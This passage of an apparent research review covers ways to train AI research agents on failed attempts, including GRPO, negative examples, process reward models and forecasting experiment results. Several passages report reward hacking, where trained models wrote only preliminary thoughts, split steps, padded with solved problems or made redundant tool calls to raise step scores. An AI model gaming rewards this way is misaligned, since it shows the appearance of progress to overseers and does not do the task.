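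FailForge looks for the cause of failure across several complete attempts. Lv and colleagues gave Kimi-K2.6 five tries at each of 2,401 software problems, and it failed all five on 832 of them. A diagnosing agent then read the failed runs, the test results and the correct fix, and wrote a short guide to investigating that kind of problem. Each guide listed when it applied, which principles a fix must respect, common pitfalls and a recommended procedure. Another model rejected guides that gave away the solution.

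Kimi-K2.6 then tried each problem five more times with its guide and solved 218 of the 832. The researchers left all failed runs out of the training data. They deleted the guide from the successful runs before training smaller models on them, so those models had to learn the behavior without the instructions.

Lv and colleagues compared this with two other ways to use five more attempts. Their smaller student model, with 4 billion weights, got these scores on SWE-bench Verified.

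| Extra training data | Problems recovered out of 832 | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59.6% |
| Five more unguided attempts | 119 | 63.0% |
| Attempts with a hint about the specific bug | 352 | 63.8% |
| Attempts with a general guide | 218 | 66.2% |

Specific hints about what was wrong recovered the most problems but trained a weaker student than general guides on how to investigate did. The guides also transferred better between problems. When Lv and colleagues gave the agent a guide written for another problem in the same codebase, it recovered 59.3% as many problems as it did with the matching guide. The equivalent figure for hints was 20.8%.

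The student also got better at choosing which files to edit. On problems it failed to solve, 45% of the files it edited needed a change after training with FailForge, compared with 33% after ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning. This percentage is closer to a measure of research judgment than the final score is, because the agent has to decide where to look before it knows what will work.

FailForge's advantage over extra sampling is less certain. It led by 3.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, where two rounds of testing the same model can differ by up to 4.8 points, according to Slinko and colleagues. For a larger student with 9 billion weights, the lead was only 0.8 points. On a multilingual version of the benchmark, each student scored the same on its first attempt with either method, though FailForge was slightly ahead when the students had five attempts.

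The diagnosing agent also saw the correct fix, which researchers working on an open question do not have. Without the fix, the smaller student's score fell from 66.2% to 64.2%. This is only 1.2 points above the 63.0% from extra sampling, which is too small a gap to settle whether an agent can usefully diagnose its failures without the answer.

### Turning a failure into a penalty

Reinforcement learning can act on failures directly. In its basic form, called the policy gradient, the model makes m attempts and the update is

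update = (1/m) × Σ rᵢ × ∇ log p(attemptᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the reward for an attempt, and ∇ log p(attemptᵢ) is the change to the weights that would make that attempt more probable. If successes have a reward of 1 and failures have a reward of 0, the failures add nothing to the sum and the update imitates the successes, much as in rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Failures have a direct effect only if their reward is negative or if training subtracts a baseline from every reward.

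A widely used method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, takes the baseline from other attempts at the same task. As Zhu and colleagues give the formula, each attempt's reward becomes an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose one attempt in eight succeeds. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331. The success gets an advantage of 0.875 ÷ 0.331, or about +2.65, and each failure gets −0.125 ÷ 0.331, or about −0.38. If seven of the eight succeed, the one failure gets about −2.65. Each failure therefore has much more influence on tasks the model can usually do than on hard ones.

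Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. When only one attempt succeeds, training therefore reinforces a good habit from the failed attempts, such as repeating measurements, overall only if the successful attempt also contains it.

When all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. This happens in 43% of groups if the agent succeeds 10% of the time, 92% if it succeeds 1% of the time, and 99% if it succeeds 0.1% of the time. Hard research has success rates at the low end of this range, so a model trained this way can learn least from the projects with the most failures.

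### Which step deserves the blame

Penalizing a whole attempt can cancel out the benefit of learning from it. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) first trained 7-billion-parameter models on correct solutions to math problems. They then added the models' own wrong solutions through preference training, which makes one answer more probable relative to another. Models trained on correct solutions paired with arbitrary wrong ones did no better than models trained on correct solutions alone, because the pairing discouraged good steps in the wrong solutions and encouraged bad steps in the correct ones.

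They got much better results by working out where each wrong solution went astray. Let Qᵢ be the probability of reaching the correct answer by continuing from just after step i. The advantage of that step is

Aᵢ = Qᵢ − Qᵢ₋₁

If a step lowers a solution's chance of success from 60% to 5%, the step's advantage is −0.55. Setlur and colleagues estimated these chances by having the model finish the solution repeatedly from each point. Their negative examples were wrong solutions cut off at the first step where the chance of success reached its lowest value.

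Setlur and colleagues found that adding negative examples chosen step by step improved accuracy as much as training on eight times as many of the original problems and solutions. Training only on the model's own correct solutions was equivalent to doubling the original data. With too many of these solutions, performance levelled off or got worse, because some contained irrelevant or wrong steps but still reached the correct answer. When the researchers deliberately inserted more such steps into correct solutions, the resulting model did worse than the one that had written them. The negative examples helped correct errors that training only on successes had reinforced.

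A model can finish a math problem many times in seconds. If a leaf project had ten decisions and the researchers ran five ten-hour continuations after each, judging one project would take 500 hours of computing. A process reward model could estimate each decision's value with far fewer reruns, if it were accurate.

How much a model learns from a failure also depends on the kind of failure. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning. The paper cites Hamdan and Yuret (2025), who found that near misses gave a much stronger learning signal than random wrong answers. On this evidence, a well-designed experiment that narrowly missed its goal should be a better negative example than a script that crashed.

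### Penalties keep alternatives open

Zhu and colleagues separated the effects of rewards and penalties by training models on only their correct answers or only their wrong ones. They used 7,500 competition math problems with eight attempts each. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on new problems from the same collection.

| Training | Correct in one attempt | Correct at least once in 256 |
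|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Reward successes only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Penalize failures only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% |
| Penalties plus rewards at one-tenth strength | 76.6% | 96.7% |

Rewarding only successes improved the model's first attempts but left it unable to solve some problems it had previously solved at least once. Each reward makes one answer more likely and all the others less likely, including other correct ones. Penalising only failures improved first attempts slightly more and kept alternative answers available. The published version, by Zhu and colleagues, adds a Llama model to the two Qwen models and reports the same overall pattern.

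Training research agents only on successes may narrow the range of directions they consider. The agents in PostTrainBench already opened with the same few strategies and seldom changed them. However, an agent that keeps alternatives available still needs to know which to choose, because it can seldom try them all.

Penalties also depend on the model already being fairly likely to produce good answers, because lowering a wrong answer's probability raises each alternative's in proportion to what it already was. If training removes a wrong answer that had a 10% chance, a correct answer with a 60% chance rises to about 67%, but one with a 0.1% chance rises only to about 0.11%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was a favorable case because it solved most of its test problems before this training began.

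A model also can't train on penalties alone indefinitely. The penalty on a token is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that token. This is close to zero when the model is almost certain of the token, so ordinary grammar and basic facts have some protection. Zhu and colleagues still saw performance decline after hundreds of updates with penalties alone, and adding the weak rewards in the last row of the table prevented this.

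### When every attempt fails

In *BaNEL*, Lee, Amos and Fanti (2025) developed a method for tasks where success is so rare that there may be none to reward, and where each test takes substantial resources. They train a second model to imitate the failures and use it to screen new proposals. They report that long training on penalties alone makes a model unusable for most tasks, so their method never directly lowers the probability of a failed attempt.

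For each proposal x, the method compares the original model's probability, p(x), with the failure model's probability, f(x). It rejects the proposal if p(x) ÷ f(x) is below a threshold, because x then looks too much like earlier failures. It runs the real test on the remaining proposals, trains another failure model on those that fail, and repeats the cycle.

The screen's benefit depends on how many proposals it rejects that would have succeeded. If it rejects 90% of proposals and none of those would have succeeded, the success rate among the rest is ten times as high. If the rejected 90% includes half of the proposals that would have succeeded, the rate is five times as high. The screen raises the success rate whenever the proposals it rejects are less likely to succeed than the average proposal.

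*Learning from failure to tackle extremely hard problems* (Lee and Fanti, 2025) describes a test in which one small model had to invent addition problems that another model would get wrong. At first, about one in 2,500 of its proposals worked. The researchers allowed at most 7,500 tests and removed every success from the training data. The method raised the success rate 278-fold on average, to roughly 11%.

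The successful problems also showed why the other model failed. It often made mistakes with numbers that began with a zero, which its training data never included, and with sums that required carrying digits. The researchers used these two patterns to write simple rules that produced a wrong answer almost every time. The method also improved a small language model's success rate on most of the hard school math problems they tried, again without training on correct answers.

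These gains required more computing but no more tests. When Lee and Fanti trained the failure model only briefly, the method did no better than simpler ones that reward attempts for differing from earlier attempts. With longer training on the same failures, it outperformed them. That trade is attractive in research, where running an experiment can take far more time and money than studying the results of the last one.

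If 2,499 of 2,500 attempts fail, a model of the failures is close to a model of everything the agent usually proposes, so screening out likely failures mostly favors unusual proposals. That worked for addition because numbers with leading zeros were unusual and effective. In research, most unusual ideas are also bad. A failure model could also steer the agent away from a good idea that failed only because of a bug.

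## Can step-by-step reward models recognise a useful dead end?

Identifying which step caused an attempt to fail requires a score for every step. A process reward model supplies these scores without rerunning the work. It reads the task and everything the agent has done so far, then gives the latest step a score, usually between 0 and 1.

Useful dead ends are hard for step-by-step reward models to score because a sound experiment that rules out a direction improves later decisions without improving the project's main metric. Developers have trained these models to predict whether a step is correct, how likely the work is to succeed after it, or how much the step changed that likelihood, and a dead end is scored differently under each target.

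### Labelling steps by hand

Developers build a process reward model by collecting attempts, labelling the steps and fine-tuning a language model to predict the labels. As with the crystal-recipe model, the attempts have to include failures. Otherwise the reward model could fit its training data perfectly by giving every step the highest score.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition math problems as positive, negative or neutral. A model based on GPT-4 had written the solutions. The labellers mostly saw wrong solutions that the current reward model rated highly, since each had to contain a mistake that the model had missed. Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions reached the correct answer, yet 73.1% of the labelled steps were correct. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way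 made each label about 2.6 times as useful as choosing them at random did.

Lightman and colleagues scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. They then used the reward model to pick the best of 100 attempts at each question from recent science and math exams. Its picks were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model, which is trained only on whether the final answer is right, and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer. The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the researchers also trained small models of both kinds on the same solutions. The models trained on step labels still did better at every amount of data tested.

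The labellers stopped at the first mistake in each solution, so the training data contained no examples of recovery. Correctness is also a weak guide to whether a step is worth taking. Early in the project, labellers could continue a solution from any acceptable step, and they often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made very slow progress. A model trained on correctness would probably score the label-smoothing test in the leaf project highly, but it might also score repeats of the test at eleven strengths highly.

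### Scoring the chance of success

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the human labellers with a second language model that finishes each solution several times from the step in question. The step's score is the share of these continuations that reach the known answer:

score = (1/N) × Σ 1[aⱼ = a*]

Here N is the number of continuations, aⱼ is the answer that continuation j reaches, a* is the correct answer, and the bracket is 1 if aⱼ matches a* and 0 otherwise. If three of eight continuations succeed, the score is 0.375. A simpler version gives a step a 1 if any continuation succeeds. Wang and colleagues trained their model on this version, with eight continuations per step. This version is lenient, because even if each continuation has only a 10% chance of success, the step still gets a 1 about 57% of the time.

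They used the resulting model to rank finished attempts and to train other models. Using it to choose among 256 attempts per problem by a model with 67 billion weights gave the right answer to 47.0% of a set of hard math problems, compared with 45.4% for choosing the most common answer. Reinforcement learning with a reward after every step raised a smaller model's accuracy on the same kind of problem from 28.6% to 33.0%, while rewarding only the outcome raised it to 31.3%.

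A program can also use the scores to guide a search, by keeping the highest-scoring partial solutions and extending only those. Using the chance of success as the score can mislead here, because it reflects all the earlier steps as well as the latest one. A step that lowers the chance from 55% to 50% scores higher than one that raises it from 10% to 30%.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, therefore add a reward for the change a step makes:

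reward = Q(after) + α × [P(after) − P(before)]

Q is the chance that the model will succeed from its current point, P is the chance that a different problem solver, called the prover, would succeed from the same point, and α sets the weight on progress. The prover has to differ from the model because ordinary reinforcement learning already accounts for progress measured by the model's own chance of success.

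The prover should be neither too weak nor too strong. One simple prover is the same model given K tries, which succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K if a single try succeeds with probability q. Suppose a step raises q from 20% to 40%. With four tries, the prover's chance of success rises from 59% to 87%, so the step counts as progress. With 32 tries, the chance is above 99.9% either way, so the step gets almost no credit. Four tries worked best in the search experiments. For the largest model tested, which had 27 billion weights, a 9-billion-weight prover was more useful than the large model itself.

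Earlier automatically labelled reward models had improved on outcome rewards by only one or two percent. On math problems, searching with progress scores was more than 8% more accurate than using an outcome model to choose among complete solutions. In reinforcement learning, progress scores improved on outcome rewards by more than 7% and needed about a sixth as much training data. Progress scores also give credit to good steps in failed attempts, and models trained with them solved some problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts.

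### Noisy labels and gamed scores

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared labels from three sources. They tested how well models trained on each found the first mistake in a solution and picked the best of eight attempts. The score for finding mistakes combines accuracy on solutions with and without mistakes.

| Source of labels | Examples | Finding mistakes | Best of eight |
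|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations (new data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model acting as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Training on human labels produced by far the best model for finding mistakes, with the least data. The models differed little when picking among attempts, and none of them beat choosing the most common answer, which scored 66.2%. A reward model can pick attempts fairly well while overlooking faulty reasoning, because some faulty solutions end in the right answer. Many existing models also gave their lowest score to the final answer, which suggests that they had largely turned into outcome models.

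Labels from continuations are noisy because a solver can recover from a wrong step or fail after a correct one. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept only the examples where the judge and the continuations agreed on where the first mistake was. This left about 40% of the data, and the resulting model found mistakes about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. But in research, the same filter might discard useful dead ends. A judge would find nothing wrong with a sound experiment that showed no effect, while continuations from it might mostly fail, so the two would disagree.

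The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process reward models for its reasoning model R1 and dropped them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and hard to check for correctness because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. It adds that a learned reward inevitably leads to reward hacking, where the model being trained raises its score without doing the task better. Repeatedly retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more computing and complicates the process. DeepSeek still found process reward models good at ranking answers and guiding search, and did not conclude that they could never work in training.

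In *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), a math model rewarded for the sum of its step scores learned to hack the reward by writing preliminary thoughts, which scored well, and never solving the problem. In other runs, models wrote answers with one step or none. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports other hacks, in which models split simple operations into many tiny correct steps or added unrelated problems that they had already solved.

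Cheng and colleagues largely fixed the problem by using the lowest step score instead of the sum. Training then needed only 30% as many steps to match the results of rewarding checked answers, and adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems worked better still. Another safeguard, used in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), is to reward changes in a fixed measure of progress. The rewards in a run then add up to the final value minus the starting value, so extra steps that make no net progress earn nothing. But a model can still exploit errors in the measure.

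Using the lowest score makes sense in a math solution, where one wrong step can invalidate everything after it. In a research project, it could make one dead end decide the whole score. Multiplying the scores has a similar effect. Ten steps that score 0.95 each have a product of 0.60, but if one of them scores 0.2 instead, the product drops to 0.13. Later steps may also score lower, since *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) found that after a reward model marks one step as wrong, it becomes more likely to mark the following steps as wrong.

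### Trial and error in data analysis

Step labels are harder to get for agents than for math solutions. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that it is often unclear whether a single agent action is correct, so developers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) says that running continuations from every step is unreliable and becomes infeasible on long tasks.

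The work closest to research is *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, by Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), which covers agents that analyze scientific and business data. Qiu and colleagues first tested reward models built for general reasoning. These models missed code that ran without an error message but gave a wrong result. They also gave very low scores to harmless trial and error, such as guessing a column name, getting an error and looking up the right name.

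Their own model, DataPRM, can run code to check a step before scoring it. It gives 1 to a sound step that directly advances the solution, 0.5 to a mistake that produces useful feedback and can be corrected, and 0 to a mistake the agent cannot recover from. The table shows how often different methods picked a successful attempt from 16 attempts.

| Method of choosing | ScienceAgentBench | DABStep |
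|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 23.1% | 38.0% |
| Math reward model, 72 billion weights | 20.5% | 29.1% |
| The agent's own model as judge | 24.4% | 39.8% |
| DataPRM without the 0.5 score | not reported | 39.8% |
| DataPRM, 4 billion weights | 25.6% | 40.9% |

The math reward model did much worse than a simple vote, so a reward model that penalizes exploration can be worse than having no reward model. DataPRM's advantage over the vote is small, at two of the 78 tasks on ScienceAgentBench. The 0.5 score accounts for about five of the 450 tasks on DABStep. Qiu and colleagues also used DataPRM in reinforcement learning, where it produced better agents than outcome rewards alone. Those agents' behavior stayed more varied, and they kept improving after the agents trained only on outcomes had levelled off.

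DataPRM recognises useful errors, but a useful dead end may contain no error. A wrong column name is a technical slip that the agent can correct in the next step. The label-smoothing test was sound but did not directly advance the solution, so none of the three scores clearly fits it. Qiu and colleagues also left out tasks that involve training models, which are the ones most like the leaf project.

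Longer tasks show more clearly when step rewards help. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit movie trailers, with a larger language model scoring each action. At first, the step rewards improved the agent's use of tools and encouraged it to look at the footage. Later, the agent made redundant tool calls and reasoned for too long, so its step scores kept rising while it completed fewer tasks.

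Zhao and colleagues reduced the weight on step rewards to zero partway through training and kept most of the early benefit. On the longest task type, where agents took more than 60 turns, the final score was 0.293, compared with 0.239 with a fixed weight and 0.201 with outcome rewards alone. On three shorter task types, the fixed weight did worse than outcome rewards alone, and the decaying weight helped little. The test set had only 26 of the longest tasks, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

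*Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of agents that do AI research, uses the measured result at each checkpoint instead of a judge's opinion. Part of its score rewards agents for keeping good results and recovering from setbacks. An agent therefore gets credit for leaving a bad direction, but not for running a small side experiment that keeps it from entering one.

### A pilot that usually fails

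Suppose an agent has the resources to pursue only one of two directions. Direction A pays 10 with a probability of 20% and otherwise nothing, while direction B always pays 3. Since A is worth only 2 on average, the agent should choose B. But if a pilot experiment that costs 0.5 can reveal whether A works, the agent can run it and then choose A if the result is good and B if it isn't. This plan is worth

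0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3 − 0.5 = 3.9

The pilot is therefore worth running, even though it leads to a dead end 80% of the time. Compared with going straight to B, the agent gains 6.5 when A works and loses 0.5 when it doesn't, for an average gain of 0.9.

A reward that counts only big successes cannot reflect this benefit. If the agent gets 1 for a payoff of 10 and 0 for anything else, running the pilot and gambling on A without one both earn the reward 20% of the time. Yet the pilot plan has an expected payoff of 3.9, compared with 2 for the gamble. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) recommends tying credit for individual steps to final success, to prevent agents from exploiting the step rewards. If success means a big payoff, this rule would also withhold credit from most good pilots.

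Even with exact payoffs, GRPO can discourage a worthwhile pilot. All the attempts in a group are at the same project, so A works either for all of them or for none. Suppose half the attempts run the pilot and half go straight to B. In the 80% of projects where A doesn't work, the pilot attempts earn 2.5 and the others earn 3. In the remaining 20%, the pilot attempts earn 9.5 and the others still earn 3. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the pilot gets an advantage of −1 in the first case and +1 in the second, regardless of the size of the difference in payoffs. Its average advantage is −0.6, so training discourages the pilot even though it earns more on average. Without the division, its average advantage would be +0.45, and training would encourage it.

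A process reward model could avoid the problem by scoring the decision to run the pilot without access to the result. If it had been trained on the payoffs of many similar pilots, its best estimate would be 3.9. However, DataPRM and the judge in the trailer experiment both score an action after receiving its result. This helps them catch bugs, but it also allows hindsight to affect the score, as with the critic in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*.

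A progress reward could give credit for the dead end, depending on the prover. If the prover would otherwise have pursued A, the pilot's negative result raises its expected payoff from 2 to 3, a gain larger than the pilot's cost. If it would have chosen B anyway, the result does not change its expected payoff.

Some failed pilots are too weak to be useful, and the reward model would also have to recognize those. If a pilot detects a working A only 30% of the time and never gives a false alarm, the plan is worth 2.92, slightly less than going straight to B. A pilot that uses this many resources has to detect a working A at least 36% of the time to be worth running. Strong and weak pilots can both be logged as "no effect", so the reward model has to judge the design of the test as well as its result.

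### Rewarding information

Another approach is to reward an agent directly for what it learns. *CIGPO* (2026) does this for agents that answer questions by reading evidence one piece at a time. The reward for each piece is

Δₜ = log p(y* | q, evidence up to t) − log p(y* | q, evidence before t)

where q is the question, y* is the correct answer and p is the probability that a language model with fixed weights gives to that answer. Keeping this model fixed stops the reward from drifting as the agent changes. An earlier method, which *A²TGPO* (2026) describes, uses the agent's own probabilities instead.

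A dead end can earn credit under this kind of reward. If the pilot shows that A doesn't work, the probability of the correct conclusion rises from 80% to 100%, a gain of 0.32 bits. If it shows that A works, the probability rises from 20% to 100%, a gain of 2.32 bits. But calculating the reward during training requires the correct answer, which nobody has for an open research question. Developers could instead use finished projects whose results later work has confirmed.

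The amount of information a test provides is also different from its value. Suppose direction C is equally likely to yield a reward of 1 or 2. A test that reveals which one would provide one bit, more than the pilot's average of 0.72 bits. But the test would be worthless, because B yields 3 and the agent would never choose C. An agent rewarded for each bit of information would still prefer this test to the pilot.

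*InfoPO* (2026) comes closer to measuring value by checking whether an observation affects what the agent does next. It bases a reward on how much the observation changes the probability of the agent's next action, and combines this with a reward for the outcome. In its experiments, high rewards went mostly to steps relevant to the task. The useless test of C would earn little, since the agent would choose B either way. But a failed pilot would also earn little if the agent already intended to choose B. An agent could also raise its reward by letting irrelevant results decide its next action.

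Rewards for surprise are the easiest to exploit, because an agent rewarded for seeing things it failed to predict can get stuck watching random noise. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. In the leaf project, an agent could collect surprises forever by rerunning the same recipe from new random starting points. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) instead rewards the agent for improving its predictions, which it cannot do on pure noise. According to *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), a curiosity reward of this kind requires a predictive model that keeps learning as the agent works. Even then, an agent could earn rewards by getting better at predicting things that don't matter to any decision, such as the payoff of C.

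An agent could instead estimate the value of each experiment directly, as in the calculation for the pilot. But before running anything, it would need the payoffs, the 20% chance that A works, and the chance that the pilot would detect this if it does.

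## Do records of past experiments help a model pick the next one?

An agent can use records of similar experiments to estimate whether a new one is likely to work. Bansal and colleagues tested forecasts made without records of earlier experiments. Other recent studies measured the effect of providing such records, though few separated failures from successes.

### Predicting the gain from a change

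In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang and colleagues at Amazon collected 2,653 records from nine research environments. Each environment has a fixed starting recipe, computing budget and test. In six, the experiments train small language models from scratch. In two, they train existing models further, on math and on code, and in the last, they try to make a finished model generate text faster. The experiments took about 172,000 hours on H100 GPUs, which comes to roughly $516,000 at the team's estimated rate of $3 an hour.

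Each record describes the environment, the exact change to the code or settings, and the gain over the starting recipe, which is negative if the change made results worse. Wang and colleagues showed Claude Opus 5 a proposed change and asked it to predict the median gain. They compared predictions made with no records, with records from the same environment, and with records from other environments. They put the records in the prompt and did not change the model's weights.

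They also gave the records to two simple statistical predictors. One estimates a new change's gain as the median gain of the most similar past changes, and the other uses a fitted weighted sum of the change's features.

### Rank correlation and regret

Wang and colleagues used two main measures of how well the predictions would guide a choice. Spearman's rank correlation compares the predicted order of the proposals with their real order:

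ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of proposals, and d is the difference between a proposal's predicted rank and its real rank. ρ is 1 if the two orders match, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If a model ranks five ideas for the leaf project correctly except that it swaps the first with the second and the fourth with the fifth, Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8.

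An agent that can run only a few experiments mainly needs the top of the list to be right. Regret measures this directly:

regret = gain of the best proposal available − gain of the best proposal chosen

The model had to choose three proposals from each pool of 16. If the best idea in a pool would lower the leaf model's error by 1.6 points, and the best of the three chosen would lower it by 1.0, the regret is 0.6 points. Ranking the two worst ideas in the wrong order lowers the rank correlation but doesn't change the regret.

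The table shows the results with records from the same environment. For the first two environments, regret is in thousandths of a bit per byte. Bits per byte measures how poorly a model predicts the correct answers to test questions. A diffusion language model fills in many tokens in parallel instead of writing them strictly in order.

| Environment | Rank correlation, no records | Rank correlation, with records | Regret, random choice | Regret, no records | Regret, with records |
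|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model | 0.62 | 0.90 | 13.2 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Diffusion language model | 0.46 | 0.78 | 10.9 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| Math training (percentage points) | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Code training (percentage points) | 0.48 | 0.62 | 4.16 | 2.20 | 0.83 |
| Faster generation (tokens per second) | 0.54 | 0.88 | 4.31 | 3.60 | 2.53 |

On average, the records raised the rank correlation from 0.506 to 0.774 and cut regret by 58%. But better ranking did not always mean better choices. For faster generation, the predictor that looks up similar changes had a rank correlation of only 0.62 but a regret of 1.62, lower than the language model's 2.53.

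Records from other environments helped less. Across five environments for training ordinary language models, they raised the average rank correlation from 0.628 to 0.729 and cut average regret by 52%. In two of the five, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement in rank correlation included zero, and in one of those, Marin, regret rose slightly.

The percentage cuts in regret are large partly because regret was already small. In these five environments, choosing at random gave an average regret of 0.0111 bits per byte. Claude averaged 0.0025 using only its general knowledge and 0.0012 when it also had the records. When Wang and colleagues retrained the starting recipes from different random starting points, the results typically varied by about 0.005. They averaged regret over 200 random divisions of the proposals into pools, but every division used the same measured results, so the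 averaging can't remove this noise.

Wang and colleagues then simulated longer projects in the small-language-model environment. In each of eight rounds, the model received 16 new proposals, chose three, and then saw their measured results. The best gain found by the end was 15.8% higher when the model started with 244 records from the same environment, and 11.6% higher when it started with 244 records from other environments. The study simulated only five projects, all drawn from the same set of 231 proposals. Each project included just 24 new experiments, about a tenth of the number in the starting records, so the method helps mainly when a laboratory already has the records.

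In this environment, adding records of past experiments helped more than using a better model. Wang and colleagues tested 13 language models. The worst model with records had a rank correlation of 0.64, and the best without them had 0.62. Raising Claude's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest setting increased it to 0.89. Scoring 16 proposals cost about $6 in model usage, or 5% of the model usage in a typical experiment.

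### When similar experiments mislead

One proposal for the Nanochat environment was a variant of Muon, a procedure for adjusting a model's weights during training. Similar changes had mostly helped in other environments, so the predictor that looks up similar changes forecast a gain of 0.018 bits per byte. But Nanochat's starting recipe already used Muon, and the variant made the result worse by 0.036. Claude, without seeing any records, predicted that it would make the result worse by 0.035.

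A record of a gain is therefore useful only if the reader knows what the change replaced. Larger images helped in the leaf project, but they may not help a recipe that already uses them. The lookup predictor generally did badly at this kind of transfer. With records from other environments, its average rank correlation was 0.36, compared with 0.63 for Claude with no records.

Records can also go out of date. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used predictions based on past records as training rewards. They found that when the set of records was fixed, the predictions eventually became worse than random guesses as the agent's proposals changed.

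Wang and colleagues recommend keeping records of experiments that brought no improvement, but they did not test what those records contribute. Every set of records mixed good and bad results, and no experiment in the main text or appendices used only successes. A direct test would compare the model's choices when given only successes with its choices when given the same number of mixed records. The study also does not show that training on the records would improve the model's judgment, because the model only read them. Wang and colleagues name such training as the next step.

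### Training on published comparisons

Two other groups did train models on experimental results, but they took the results from published work. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built pairs of competing ideas from the results in conference papers. Given a research goal and descriptions of both ideas, the model predicted which one did better on most of the benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and combined it with a program that looked up related papers. They tested the combined system on 1,585 later pairs and counted an answer as correct only if it stayed correct when they swapped the order of the ideas.

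The trained system was right 77% of the time. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 got about half of the pairs right, even when given the same papers. On 45 pairs about language processing, the system got 29 right, while the majority vote of five specialists got 22. Training GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning, keeping only the reasoning that led to correct answers, did not help.

Every pair contains a loser, so this training does include failures of a kind, but the losers are mostly earlier methods that worked well enough to be published. Wen and colleagues discarded ideas whose original paper they could not find, so a direction that somebody tried and never wrote up could not appear. The pairs also give a model a possible shortcut, because the new method in a paper usually wins. Wen and colleagues checked for several such shortcuts and found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea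 had won, though the system slightly favored longer descriptions.

Their small test on unpublished ideas is more relevant to a research agent. An earlier study had paid researchers to carry out 35 new ideas, averaging 103 hours each, and recorded the results whether or not the ideas worked. The system correctly predicted whether the idea would beat its baseline in 21 of 33 usable cases (63.6%). Flipping a coin would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of skill on unpublished work.

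For *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) made 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their scores on a benchmark. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, to predict which method in a pair scored higher. It got 77.1% of the test pairs right, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. A pair again counted as right only if the model chose correctly with the methods in both orders, so independent random guesses would score 25%.

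This advantage disappeared on leaderboards outside language processing, where the trained model scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. The ideas in the original test were not in the training data, but they came from the same leaderboards and years. The model may therefore have learned which kinds of method do well on a particular leaderboard, which is useful only to an agent working on a similar problem. A version trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did slightly better outside language processing, at 49.1%, but its stated reasons were often superficial. It sometimes wrote that an idea was better because it was more recent, even though the descriptions included no dates.

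A leaderboard also leaves out most failures, because researchers rarely submit a method that did badly. Mule and colleagues suggest using their model to narrow down a list of ideas, but did not test that use.

### Training on an agent's own logs

Logs from automated runs can include the failures that papers and leaderboards omit. Ko and colleagues trained MLE-World on 497,056 programs that agents had written and run for 17 machine-learning tasks, including programs that crashed. On 1,700 other programs for the same tasks, its predicted output agreed with the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the better of two much larger models without this training.

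Much of this accuracy comes from familiarity with the particular tasks. MLE-World predicted the score to within 5% in 78.1% of cases, but a simple rule based on the most common results for each task did so in 55.2%. The larger models did far worse than the rule because they lacked information about what scores to expect. Much of what MLE-World predicts is also whether and how a program will crash, so its accuracy is better evidence of skill at spotting bugs than at choosing directions.

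Logs can also help predict how a training run in progress will end. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) gave language models the first 20% of public training runs and asked them to predict the rest. Adding related runs to the prompt cut forecast error by 39% on loss curves, which track a model's prediction error during training. A small model trained on public runs matched the best large model on these curves. But no method reliably identified failing runs in advance, so an agent could not use these forecasts to decide when to stop a run.

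### Letting predictions steer the search

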